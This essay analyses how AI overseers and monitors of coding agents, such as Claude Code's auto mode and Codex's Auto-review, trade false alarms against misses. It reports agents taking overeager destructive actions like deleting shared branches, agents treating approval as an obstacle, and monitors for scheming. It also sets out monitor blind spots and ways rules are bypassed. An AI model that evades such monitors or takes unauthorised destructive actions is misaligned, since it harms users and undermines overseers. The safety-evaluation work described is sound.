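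The largest model in the policy study, GPT-5.6-sol, was less sensitive to wording than the small judges. Rewording the policy flipped its verdicts no more often than running the same prompt twice, while switching the policy from strict to lenient changed 118 of 200 verdicts, all in the right direction. So the claim that wording matters only when it changes the strictness is false for the small judges but might hold for the strongest models, at least for careful paraphrases. One model is not enough to settle this, and nobody has tested a policy with hundreds of clauses.

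### The proposed Judge Card

Because these effects vary so much between models, Weng and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes verdicts from an AI judge should also publish a "Judge Card". The card records the model's version, the policy, the settings, the date of the test, and how often the judge disagrees with itself. It also reports excess flips under equivalent rewrites, the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go the right way, and the share of "unreasonable" flips, which happen on a clear transcript under a rewrite that keeps the policy's meaning.

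A single score combines them:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × (1 − share in the right direction) + 0.3 × share unreasonable]

Negative scores count as zero. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, the highest of the five, with figures of 1.1%, 99% and 18%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.47 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28. Gemini 3 Flash often returned verdicts in a broken format, so its score is between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how you count those verdicts.

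GPT-5.6-sol scores only 0.54 because 31% of its flips were unreasonable. That score seems harsh, since its verdicts flipped no more often after a rewrite than when the same input was repeated. The flips may well be ordinary inconsistency, which is a fault but has little to do with wording.

The score also leaves out proportion, even though Weng and colleagues list it as a requirement, and it doesn't measure catch rates or false alarms. An overseer could score a perfect 1 without reading the transcript, by rejecting everything under a strict policy and accepting everything under any other. The researchers intend the card to accompany accuracy figures, and it would be misleading without them.

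The most useful part of the card is probably the requirement to name the policy, because a judge that is steady under one company's policy may not be steady under another's. When the researchers repeated the test with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips among the small judges to the most, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 0.5%.

### Side effects of longer prompts, quotations and temperature

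Developers often add detail to a prompt to make verdicts more accurate, but this can also change how strict the judge is. The shortest prompt Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried gave the judge a minimal instruction, and the longest added detailed rules, a step-by-step reasoning procedure, and more examples. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest to 52.4% with the longest, and nine of the ten models became stricter.

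Accuracy barely changed. A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes about 21 errors on 600 items. At a leniency of 81.3%, about 17 of those errors are wrong answers accepted and four are right answers rejected. At 52.4%, the split is about 11 to 10. The longer prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, as a lower cut-off would. The experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of the added rules and examples. Raising the reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

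The format of the answer can also affect a judge's strictness. In the toxicity ratings, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, after conversion to a seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated zero as "neutral" when it was only the middle of the scale. Here, longer prompts brought the judges closer to the human ratings by explaining what each score meant.

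When Yang and colleagues asked a monitor to support its verdict with a quotation, it missed fewer explicit safety violations, but false alarms rose sharply. They suspect that a monitor told to provide evidence over-interprets any passage it can easily quote. The request helped little with sycophancy, which tends to be spread through the whole answer. Asking for evidence can therefore make a monitor quicker to flag one kind of misbehaviour while barely affecting how it judges another. Warnings to distrust the agent's reasoning may have similar side effects.

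Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changed both the criterion and sensitivity in Cacioli's trivia experiment, though Cacioli had expected it to change only the criterion. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion became more cautious, and the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better.

Higher temperatures spread out the probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart but did not make the models more knowledgeable. They also led the models to give different and often worse answers. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

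An overseer judges a transcript that someone else has produced, so temperature may affect it differently. Suppose an overseer gives a verdict without reasoning first, and at a temperature of 1 it blocks each harmful action with a probability of 90% and each sound one with a probability of 10%. Doubling the temperature would move these probabilities to 75% and 25%. The criterion would stay at 0 but d' would fall from about 2.6 to 1.3, so the overseer would become less reliable but no more suspicious.

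### Training a monitor

Developers can also train a model on examples of misbehaviour, but this too can accidentally change how strict it is. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on different sets of examples. Training on insecure code cut the model's misses on insecure code from 59% to zero and its false alarms from 29% to 3%.

They then tested the same monitors on gaming in programming tasks, which none of the training sets contained. The table gives the monitors' catch rates, converted from their miss rates, along with d' and c.

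| Training examples | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 35% | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Insecure code | 14% | 6% | 0.47 | +1.32 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 93% | 89% | 0.25 | −1.35 |
| All the training data | 30% | 7% | 0.95 | +1.00 |

Training on insecure code made the monitor far more lenient towards gaming, while training on sycophantic answers made it flag almost everything. Neither made it noticeably better at recognising gaming.

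Training on all the data made the monitor better, by the formulas, at telling gaming from sound work. Misses rose from 49% to 70%, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure to generalise, but false alarms fell from 35% to 7%. The monitor still wasn't good at telling the two apart, and it would need a lower cut-off to be of much use.

### What a developer can rely on

Instructing an overseer to be stricter or more lenient reliably shifts its verdicts in that direction, but the size of the shift varies between models and depends on details that should not matter. A developer therefore has to measure the shift by testing the exact model and policy on examples whose correct verdicts are known.

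Counting votes from several judges gives a developer finer control over strictness. Jain and colleagues had 14 judges vote on each piece of feedback. A simple majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, the catch rate rose to 30.9%, with false alarms at 4.5%. For the same set of votes, lowering the number needed to reject can only add rejections, whether correct or mistaken, and the developer can see exactly which outcomes each step changes.

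However, the panel needs 14 verdicts on every item, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number. The panel was also only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone at telling valid feedback from invalid, with a d' of about 1.2 compared with about 1.1, and it still accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

If the aim is only to estimate how much of a model's work is valid, it may be easier to leave the judge lenient and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid work and 75% of invalid work. If it accepts 94.4% of a new model's output, the true share of valid work is (94.4 − 75) ÷ (96 − 75), or about 92%. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with human labels for the output of five models, and reduced the largest error in their estimates to 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a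 judge's error rates are similar across the models it judges. It also corrects only totals, so an overseer can't use it to decide which action to block.

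## Choosing how many false alarms to accept for each catch

Correcting a total doesn't tell an overseer what to do with the action in front of it. Blocking does damage only if the action is sound, and allowing it does damage only if it is harmful. The overseer should therefore block when

chance of harm × cost of a miss > chance that the action is sound × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should block any action with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful. Most of the actions it blocked near that threshold would be harmless, but blocking them would still be the right decision.

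How likely an action is to be harmful depends partly on what the overseer sees and partly on the base rate, p. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence accompanies harmful actions than sound ones. Multiplying this ratio by p / (1 − p), the odds of harm before the overseer looks at anything, gives the odds of harm afterwards. Putting those odds into the inequality and rearranging it gives a rule:

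reject when likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In the branch case, suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a vague request followed by a batch deletion is 200 times as common among harmful actions as among sound ones. The first bracket is 999. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a ratio of 200 is well below the 999 needed to block the deletion, and the overseer should allow it, since it has only about a 17% chance of being harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio only has to exceed about 100, and the overseer should block the deletion.

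### Auto mode with one harmful action in 1,000

A developer can use the same reasoning to choose between operating points. Anthropic's figures for auto mode cover two, the first stage alone and both stages together. The figures don't include a base rate, so suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are sound.

The first stage alone would catch about 93 of the harmful actions and wrongly block about 8,500 of the sound ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. Before rounding, the first stage alone catches 10.4 more harmful actions and raises about 8,090 more false alarms, or roughly 780 for each extra catch. Running the first stage alone is better only if a missed harmful action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm.

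If a false alarm takes a minute of the agent's time, 780 of them take 13 hours. If the agent's time is worth as much as a colleague's, preventing the loss of two weeks of the colleague's work would justify the extra false alarms, but preventing the loss of an hour would not. If the agent's time is worth a tenth as much, preventing a loss of about an hour and twenty minutes is enough.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. Its last two columns show how many false alarms a miss must outweigh for each option to be worthwhile.

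| Base rate | Correct blocks, first stage alone | Correct blocks, both stages | Both stages beat no overseer above | First stage alone beats both stages above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% | 0.5 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% | 4.8 | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 48 | 7,800 |

At a base rate of one bad action in 1,000, about five of every six blocks would be mistaken even with both stages running. This would happen despite a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, because sound actions far outnumber bad ones.

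For the same reason, the number of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm an overseer has prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block even if the agent does nothing wrong.

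The calculation also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. In Claude Code, most lead to a single retry, but the twentieth block in a session stops the agent. An agent doing only sound work would reach its twentieth block after an average of about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages. So for long unattended jobs, the first stage alone could be a bad choice even if a miss does somewhat more harm than 780 retries.

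### When people have to read the flags

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Automated filters and summaries determine which 50 people read. From the published figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the monitors examine 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At that volume, a single monitor would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million or less to raise no more than 50 false alarms a week.

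When reviewers can read only a fixed number of transcripts, making the monitor more suspicious doesn't get more of them read. A false alarm does extra harm only when it displaces a real case from review, and then it is as bad as missing that case. The monitor therefore needs to rank the most worrying transcripts first, which depends more on its sensitivity (how well it distinguishes real cases from harmless ones) than on its cut-off.

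In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. They expect scheming to be rare, so they argue that a monitor is usable only if its false-alarm rate is low enough. They focused on catch rates at false-alarm rates below 20%.

That limit is still very generous. If 1 transcript in 1,000 contains scheming, a 20% false-alarm rate would produce nearly 20,000 false alarms per 100,000 transcripts. Half of the 7,500 transcripts in the test contained scheming, so the test would have made the burden on reviewers look far lighter than it would be in use. Trying a range of prompts improved the monitors but didn't solve this problem, and more elaborate automated tuning brought no further gain on the test transcripts.

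Flags can also arrive in bursts. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear them. They would surely work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough. The agents could keep acting in the meantime.

### How OpenAI tuned its code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues write OpenAI's test of whether a comment is worth making as a formula:

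value = P(correct) × harm prevented − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Unlike the rule for blocking, this includes a cost that the programmer pays whether or not the comment is right. The comment has positive value when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (harm prevented + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and that a wrong one wastes another ten. If missing a problem would waste an hour, the reviewer should mention it when it is at least 21% sure. If missing it would waste ten minutes, the reviewer needs to be 75% sure. If missing it would waste only two minutes, the required probability is 125%, so the reviewer should stay silent even when it is certain. OpenAI's example of a correct comment that may not be worth making is one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

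OpenAI varied how readily the reviewer commented by changing its instructions, from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. For each instruction, the researchers plotted recall, which is the catch rate, against precision, the share of comments that are correct. Along the resulting curve, the reviewer finds more bugs only by making more mistaken comments. A developer who has such a curve for the exact model and task can see how much each wording changes the catch rate and the share of correct comments.

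Better models and better information improved the whole tradeoff between catches and false alarms. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher recall and precision than GPT-5, and GPT-5 found more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run its code. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it still found many important bugs but raised a great many false alarms.

OpenAI does not publish values for the costs in its formula, and it describes its chosen balance as "an opinionated guess". Individual projects can override it with their own instructions. In use, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure suggests the comments are often useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

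The same reasoning supports using a much more suspicious checker in training. Faults are probably common while a model is learning, and no programmer has to read the verdicts. The checker can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks, so it can enforce the exact instructions without inferring what the programmer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and deployment risks failure in both, and they train the deployed reviewer separately.

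The case for over-sensitive checking is strongest if the false alarms are scattered rather than concentrated on one kind of action. A checker that rejected every branch deletion would withhold credit even from sound deletions, and the model would probably learn never to delete branches.

### What constant prompts do to people

A program that asks permission before every command is like an overseer that flags everything, and nearly all of its alarms are false. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts. They are willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, although someone may reject a plan as clumsy without thinking it dangerous. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

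Anthropic, which makes auto mode, tested how well people catch dangerous commands under these conditions. It published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

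The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Auto mode allowed 116 commands, so having these testers check the commands it allowed would have stopped about one in twenty of its misses.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

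Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this comparison, and an overseer that rejected everything would have scored 100%. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, their d' was about 0.8 and their criterion about +1.5, which would make them poor at spotting danger and very reluctant to refuse. They also had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own project. The result therefore describes people clicking through a stream of prompts, and a careful reviewer would do better. Anthropic conceded in its earlier account of auto mode that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

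Data from real use supports the experiment's result, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those flagged sessions, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it could mislead if the safety systems flagged the two modes at different rates.

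If people's attention fades in this way, a more suspicious overseer can prevent less harm. Suppose an overseer sends 90% of harmful actions to a user, who refuses 17% of those. Together they stop about 15% of all harmful actions. If a stricter overseer sends 98% but raises so many false alarms that the user refuses only 5% of the harmful actions it sends, they stop about 5%.

### When a single miss could be catastrophic

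Weighing false alarms against misses still makes sense when one miss could leak a company's entire source code or wipe its production database. Suppose that one action in a million would be catastrophic, and that each catastrophe does as much harm as ten million false alarms. The threshold for the likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so the overseer should block any action unless the evidence is at least ten times as typical of sound work as of harmful work.

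That conclusion is right for some actions. Claude Code now has a category of "hard denies", actions that auto mode's overseer is designed never to approve. One example is sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But deleting a temporary file cannot leak the source code, so the risk of a leak is no reason to block it. The objection supports being strict about the few kinds of action that could be catastrophic, and much less strict about everything else.

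An overseer that is strict about every action can also lead to more catastrophes, because people can switch it off. If auto mode ran only its first stage and the false alarms drove away just over 11% of users, it would catch fewer harmful actions in total than with both stages, assuming those users' agents were as dangerous as anyone else's. A company can forbid its staff to switch the overseer off, but it then has to put up with all the blocked work.

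The objection is much stronger when false alarms use only machine time. In Anthropic's search for break-ins during security tests, Claude reviewed about 2.3 million transcripts for each incident it found. That much review was probably reasonable for a one-off search.

For rare harms, the threshold depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the severity of a miss. Two developers will therefore set about the same threshold if one thinks a catastrophe is ten times less likely but ten times worse than the other does. Estimates of either figure can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a developer should check whether the chosen threshold still makes sense across the whole plausible range.

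Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given its experiment, that advice seems sound only if such reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention to them.

### How much to trust an error rate

The estimate of 780 false alarms per extra catch rests on the same 52 real overeager actions that leave the true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. That range is a Wilson interval, a standard estimate of which true rates are reasonably compatible with a test result. For x misses in n cases, the 95% range is

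[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

Here x is 9 and n is 52. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, since 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions give a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The choice between the two operating points depends on even fewer actions, the roughly five that the first stage caught and the second let through. For five out of 52, the range is roughly 4% to 21%. The two operating points could therefore break even with a miss counted as equal to anywhere from about 400 to 1,900 false alarms, before allowing for any doubt about the base rate.

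A developer needs around 600 harmful cases to estimate a miss rate of about 17% to within three percentage points. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmful cases with no misses. Real cases are hard to collect in such numbers. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, finding 600 harmful ones would mean examining 600,000 actions. Finding misses among the actions an overseer has allowed is even slower. With both stages of auto mode, reviewers would have to read almost 6,000 allowed actions to find each harmful one.

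Developers therefore often write artificial cases, and the error rates depend on how they write them. Apollo Research planted attacks in real coding sessions to test auto mode, and Anthropic used a set of the successful ones to strengthen the overseer, mainly by giving it more context about the project. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened overseer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Using unseen attacks helps check that the overseer improved on more than the attacks used to strengthen it, but Anthropic does not report how the false alarm rate changed.

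An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate for auto mode than Anthropic's 17%. The study used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. Many of the misses came from file edits, which the overseer doesn't check inside the project. Anthropic allows these edits automatically because users can review them later in the project's history. A developer needs to know how often the overseer misjudges the actions it checks, and also how much harm comes from actions it doesn't check.

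A developer can also estimate the base rate from the share of actions that an overseer flags, using the correction that works for lenient judges:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If auto mode blocked 0.5% of actions, the formula would give (0.5 − 0.4) / (83 − 0.4), or about 0.12%, which is roughly 1 harmful action in 800. But if the real false-alarm rate were 0.3% rather than 0.4%, the estimate would be about 1 in 400, and if it were 0.5%, the estimate would be zero. All three false-alarm rates are compatible with Anthropic's test. When harm is rarer than false alarms, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate.

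The correction worked better for Jain and colleagues partly because invalid feedback was fairly common, at about 7.5%. They also had far more data, with 196 acceptance rates from 14 judges and 14 sets of feedback. They used these to estimate 42 unknowns, the share of valid feedback from each model and two error rates for each judge, and human labels kept the estimates close to the true values. A company with one overseer and very rare harm has neither advantage.

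### Testing the whole chain

A company that monitors agents after they have acted needs to know what share of attacks the whole review process catches. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters pass on half of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. The process catches only 36% of attacks, and a monitor that flagged every attack would raise that to just 40%.

GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot work out this figure for either Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies test their monitors with artificial attacks. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This would be weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases, because the monitor might miss the same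 subtle cases that employees do.

GovAI asks companies to report what share of their agents' output they monitor in each kind of deployment, what share of artificial attacks reaches a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewer escalates, and how long they take to detect an attack. It also asks them to make the artificial attacks resemble real ones.

The delay matters because a catch may come too late. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for another two and a half hours.

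Human review is the least tested part of the chain. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read the flags at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known faults, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker, throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people. The US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays to see how often they notice. Such tests probably make detection look better than it is, since people and models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

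*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside assessors could also inspect how a company has handled past flags and how quickly reviewers reached them. But close inspection is expensive, and the findings may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring. When the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined one incident involving OpenAI's agents, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Planting faults is probably cheap enough to repeat each time a company changes a monitor or the filters behind it.

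## Combining a quick suspicious check with a slower careful one

An overseer that applies one cut-off to every action can catch more bad actions only by raising more false alarms. A developer can avoid part of this tradeoff by examining some actions more closely than others and by letting a careful check overrule a suspicious one. Claude Code's auto mode does both. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, so its design now affects many agents.

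### Actions that skip the overseer

Claude Code always allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search the code. It also lets the agent edit most files inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the overseer, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

Users can write rules that let particular commands run without a prompt, and broad rules would leave the overseer with little to check. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule almost as permissive, such as one allowing anything that starts with "python". Auto mode suspends rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Even a narrow rule can let a destructive command through, so Anthropic offers a setting that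 sends nearly every shell command to the overseer, though the agent then has to wait for more verdicts.

Other rules apply before the overseer and involve no judgment. A company can forbid a command, and a user can require their own approval for certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders. Such rules are predictable, but an agent can easily bypass them by accident. For example, a rule that matches commands starting with "git push", which sends changes to a shared server, misses the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words.

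### Why the suspicious check comes first

Auto mode's quick first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and lets through any action it doesn't flag. A second stage then checks each flagged action. It gets the same input as the first stage except for a final instruction to reason carefully, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

On Anthropic's published error rates, the first stage would flag about 850 of 10,000 sound actions, and the second would release about 810 of those. The second stage also releases about one in nine of the real overeager actions that the first stage catches. The combined rates are products:

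catch rate of both stages = 93.4% × 89% ≈ 83%

false-alarm rate of both stages = 8.5% × 4.7% ≈ 0.4%

In each line, the second figure is the share of the first stage's flags that the second stage upholds. That share can't exceed 100%, so even with a perfect second stage, the system can't catch more than 93.4% of these actions. If the first stage lets the branch deletion through, the second stage never checks the command and the branches are deleted.

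This is why the quick check has to be the suspicious one. By the earlier calculation, a first stage that wrongly flagged only 0.4% of sound actions would catch about 59% of the overeager ones, and no second stage could raise that share. A low cut-off produces many false alarms, but most of them only require some extra computation.

A second reviewer could instead check what the first one allows, with the power to block requests but not to approve any the first has denied. Jing, Chen and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), using 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems. The systems' own software determined the right answer for each request. On its own, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B approved one forbidden request and denied ten permitted ones. Adding OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer prevented the wrong approval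 but blocked another 171 permitted requests.

That result is partly due to the first reviewer leaving only one mistake for the second to catch. A smaller Qwen model approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, so a second reviewer would have had far more mistakes to catch. But a second reviewer that can only block requests can't correct the first reviewer's false alarms, and it adds its own.

Some blocks come from formatting errors rather than suspicion. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller model for a structured explanation with its verdict, it often answered in a format that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the action. In one run, none of 80 forbidden actions got through, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable answers. Only ten of 80 permitted actions got through. Forcing the answers into a readable format raised the number of permitted actions that got through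 to 71, and all the forbidden actions were still blocked. Claude Code and Codex also block when they can't read the overseer's answer, so a developer who sees too many blocks should check for unreadable answers before changing the policy.

### Different rules for different stakes

Auto mode's block rules cover four kinds of action: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The rules have narrow exceptions. For example, the agent may install software packages that the project already lists, because the user has in effect chosen them.

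According to Anthropic's configuration guide, nothing in the current version overrides a hard deny, such as the built-in rule against leaking data. Soft denies cover actions such as force-pushing or releasing software to customers, and an exception can override them. The user can also override them, but only by describing the action directly and specifically, as in "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

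Auto mode can therefore be very strict about leaks without being equally strict about deleting files. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much unnecessary access security systems leave open, quantifies such differences. It gives a weight of 1 to an unneeded action that is reversible and affects only the user, and 27 to an irreversible one that affects other people or moves money. Deleting a colleague's only copy of a branch would get a weight of 27.

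Sharma and colleagues tested five systems, including auto mode. Two of them left almost the same weighted share of unneeded actions open, but the slightly stricter one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. A system can therefore be strict about unnecessary actions without preventing much useful work. The test's standard is stricter than auto mode's, since it counts even a harmless look at a bank balance as excessive if the task doesn't need it.

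The overseer's strictness also depends on what counts as outside the user's own systems. By default, auto mode trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the shared servers already linked to that project. Users can describe other trusted places in ordinary language. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's code-hosting account and main internal services, because that removes the most common false alarms. The overseer is then more lenient towards those places but just as strict about unknown ones.

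This flexibility creates risks. A downloaded project could bring its own exceptions, so auto mode ignores such settings when they are stored inside a project. However, an employee's personal exception can override a company's soft deny. A user who writes a new list of soft denies without including the defaults also removes every built-in one, including the rule against force-pushing.

### Judging the risk and judging the permission

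In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the overseer misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, rather than how dangerous it was. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action once, and the overseer treated that as permission to do it again. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

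The overseer has to judge how much harm an action could do and whether the user agreed to it. Deleting twelve branches from a shared server is irreversible even if the user listed them for deletion, but the list makes it authorised. Even after recognising the danger, the overseer still needs to check whether the user's instructions cover the type of action, the specific branches and the extent of the deletion.

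Anthropic tried showing the overseer the agent's actions without the user's messages, so it could judge only the risk. This version had the fewest misses of the versions Anthropic tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Jing and colleagues separated the two judgments by keeping the action fixed and changing only the permission. For instance, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. They tested 40 actions, each in two permitted and two forbidden situations. Qwen3Guard, a model that checks for unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The wording of a refund contains nothing unsafe, so the model had almost no basis for telling permitted requests from forbidden ones.

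Two of the other models judged all 160 cases correctly, so current models can assess permission well when they have explicit records of who granted what, as they did here. The result is weak evidence of how well the same models would handle a request like "clean up the PR", which leaves much more to interpretation.

Auto mode does better when the user states a clear limit. In one session at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The overseer blocked the change because the role went far beyond the request.

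Codex's reviewer assesses risk and user authorisation separately. The policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* allows low-risk and medium-risk actions unless a rule forbids them, and denies critical-risk actions. It allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. OpenAI (2026) describes the same approach in an account of how its staff use Codex. The Codex app can display both assessments for a reviewed action, which should help someone investigating a miss see whether the reviewer misjudged the risk or the authorisation.

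### Giving the overseer more information

An overseer misses some harmful actions because it lacks a fact. Pushing code to a team's private server is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one may be a leak, and the two commands can look much the same. An overseer that doesn't know which kind of server the code is going to can stop more leaks only by blocking more routine pushes too.

After Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode, Anthropic gave the overseer details such as whether a destination is public, private or trusted. It also showed the overseer the state of the project before any command that could discard unsaved work. The miss rate on those synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The overseer was probably judging the attacks differently, not just rejecting more of them, because the new version also missed a few attacks that the old one had caught. A lower cut-off would only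 have added rejections. However, a few verdicts may have changed by chance.

Anthropic also wrote explicit rules about where different kinds of data may go, so the information was not the only change. The information probably still mattered a good deal, because a rule against sending confidential code to a public server is of little use to an overseer that can't tell which servers are public.

The overseer still has to guess some of these facts. It is instructed to treat a code repository as private unless the address, or something it can read in the conversation, indicates otherwise. It can read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but in Claude Code it can't read the results of those commands. If the agent looks up a repository and learns that it is public, the overseer doesn't see that result. Anthropic accepts this gap because the results may contain instructions planted by an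 attacker.

### Why Auto-review's figures can't be compared with auto mode's

Codex's reviewer is a separate agent that examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues keep it apart from the working agent because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat the approval step as one more obstacle. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does. If it has to examine too many routine actions, OpenAI advises extending the sandbox slightly to cover them rather than making the reviewer more lenient.

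The table compares the published results.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Reading, and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Rejections in ordinary use | 0.4% of 10,000 employee actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The rejection rates describe different sets of actions. Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate covers only requests to leave the sandbox, which make up about 7% of all actions in OpenAI's example, so its rejections come to about 0.07% of all actions. Some of the rejections may also have been correct, because Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with users' own approvals, and users approve dangerous commands too.

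The catch rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, while Auto mode caught 83% of real ones. But Auto mode's figure comes from only 52 cases, so its true catch rate could plausibly match Auto-review's. The 7.3-point gap between the two is also smaller than the 11.3-point gap between Auto mode's own results on real overeager actions and on synthetic data leaks, of which it caught 94.3%.

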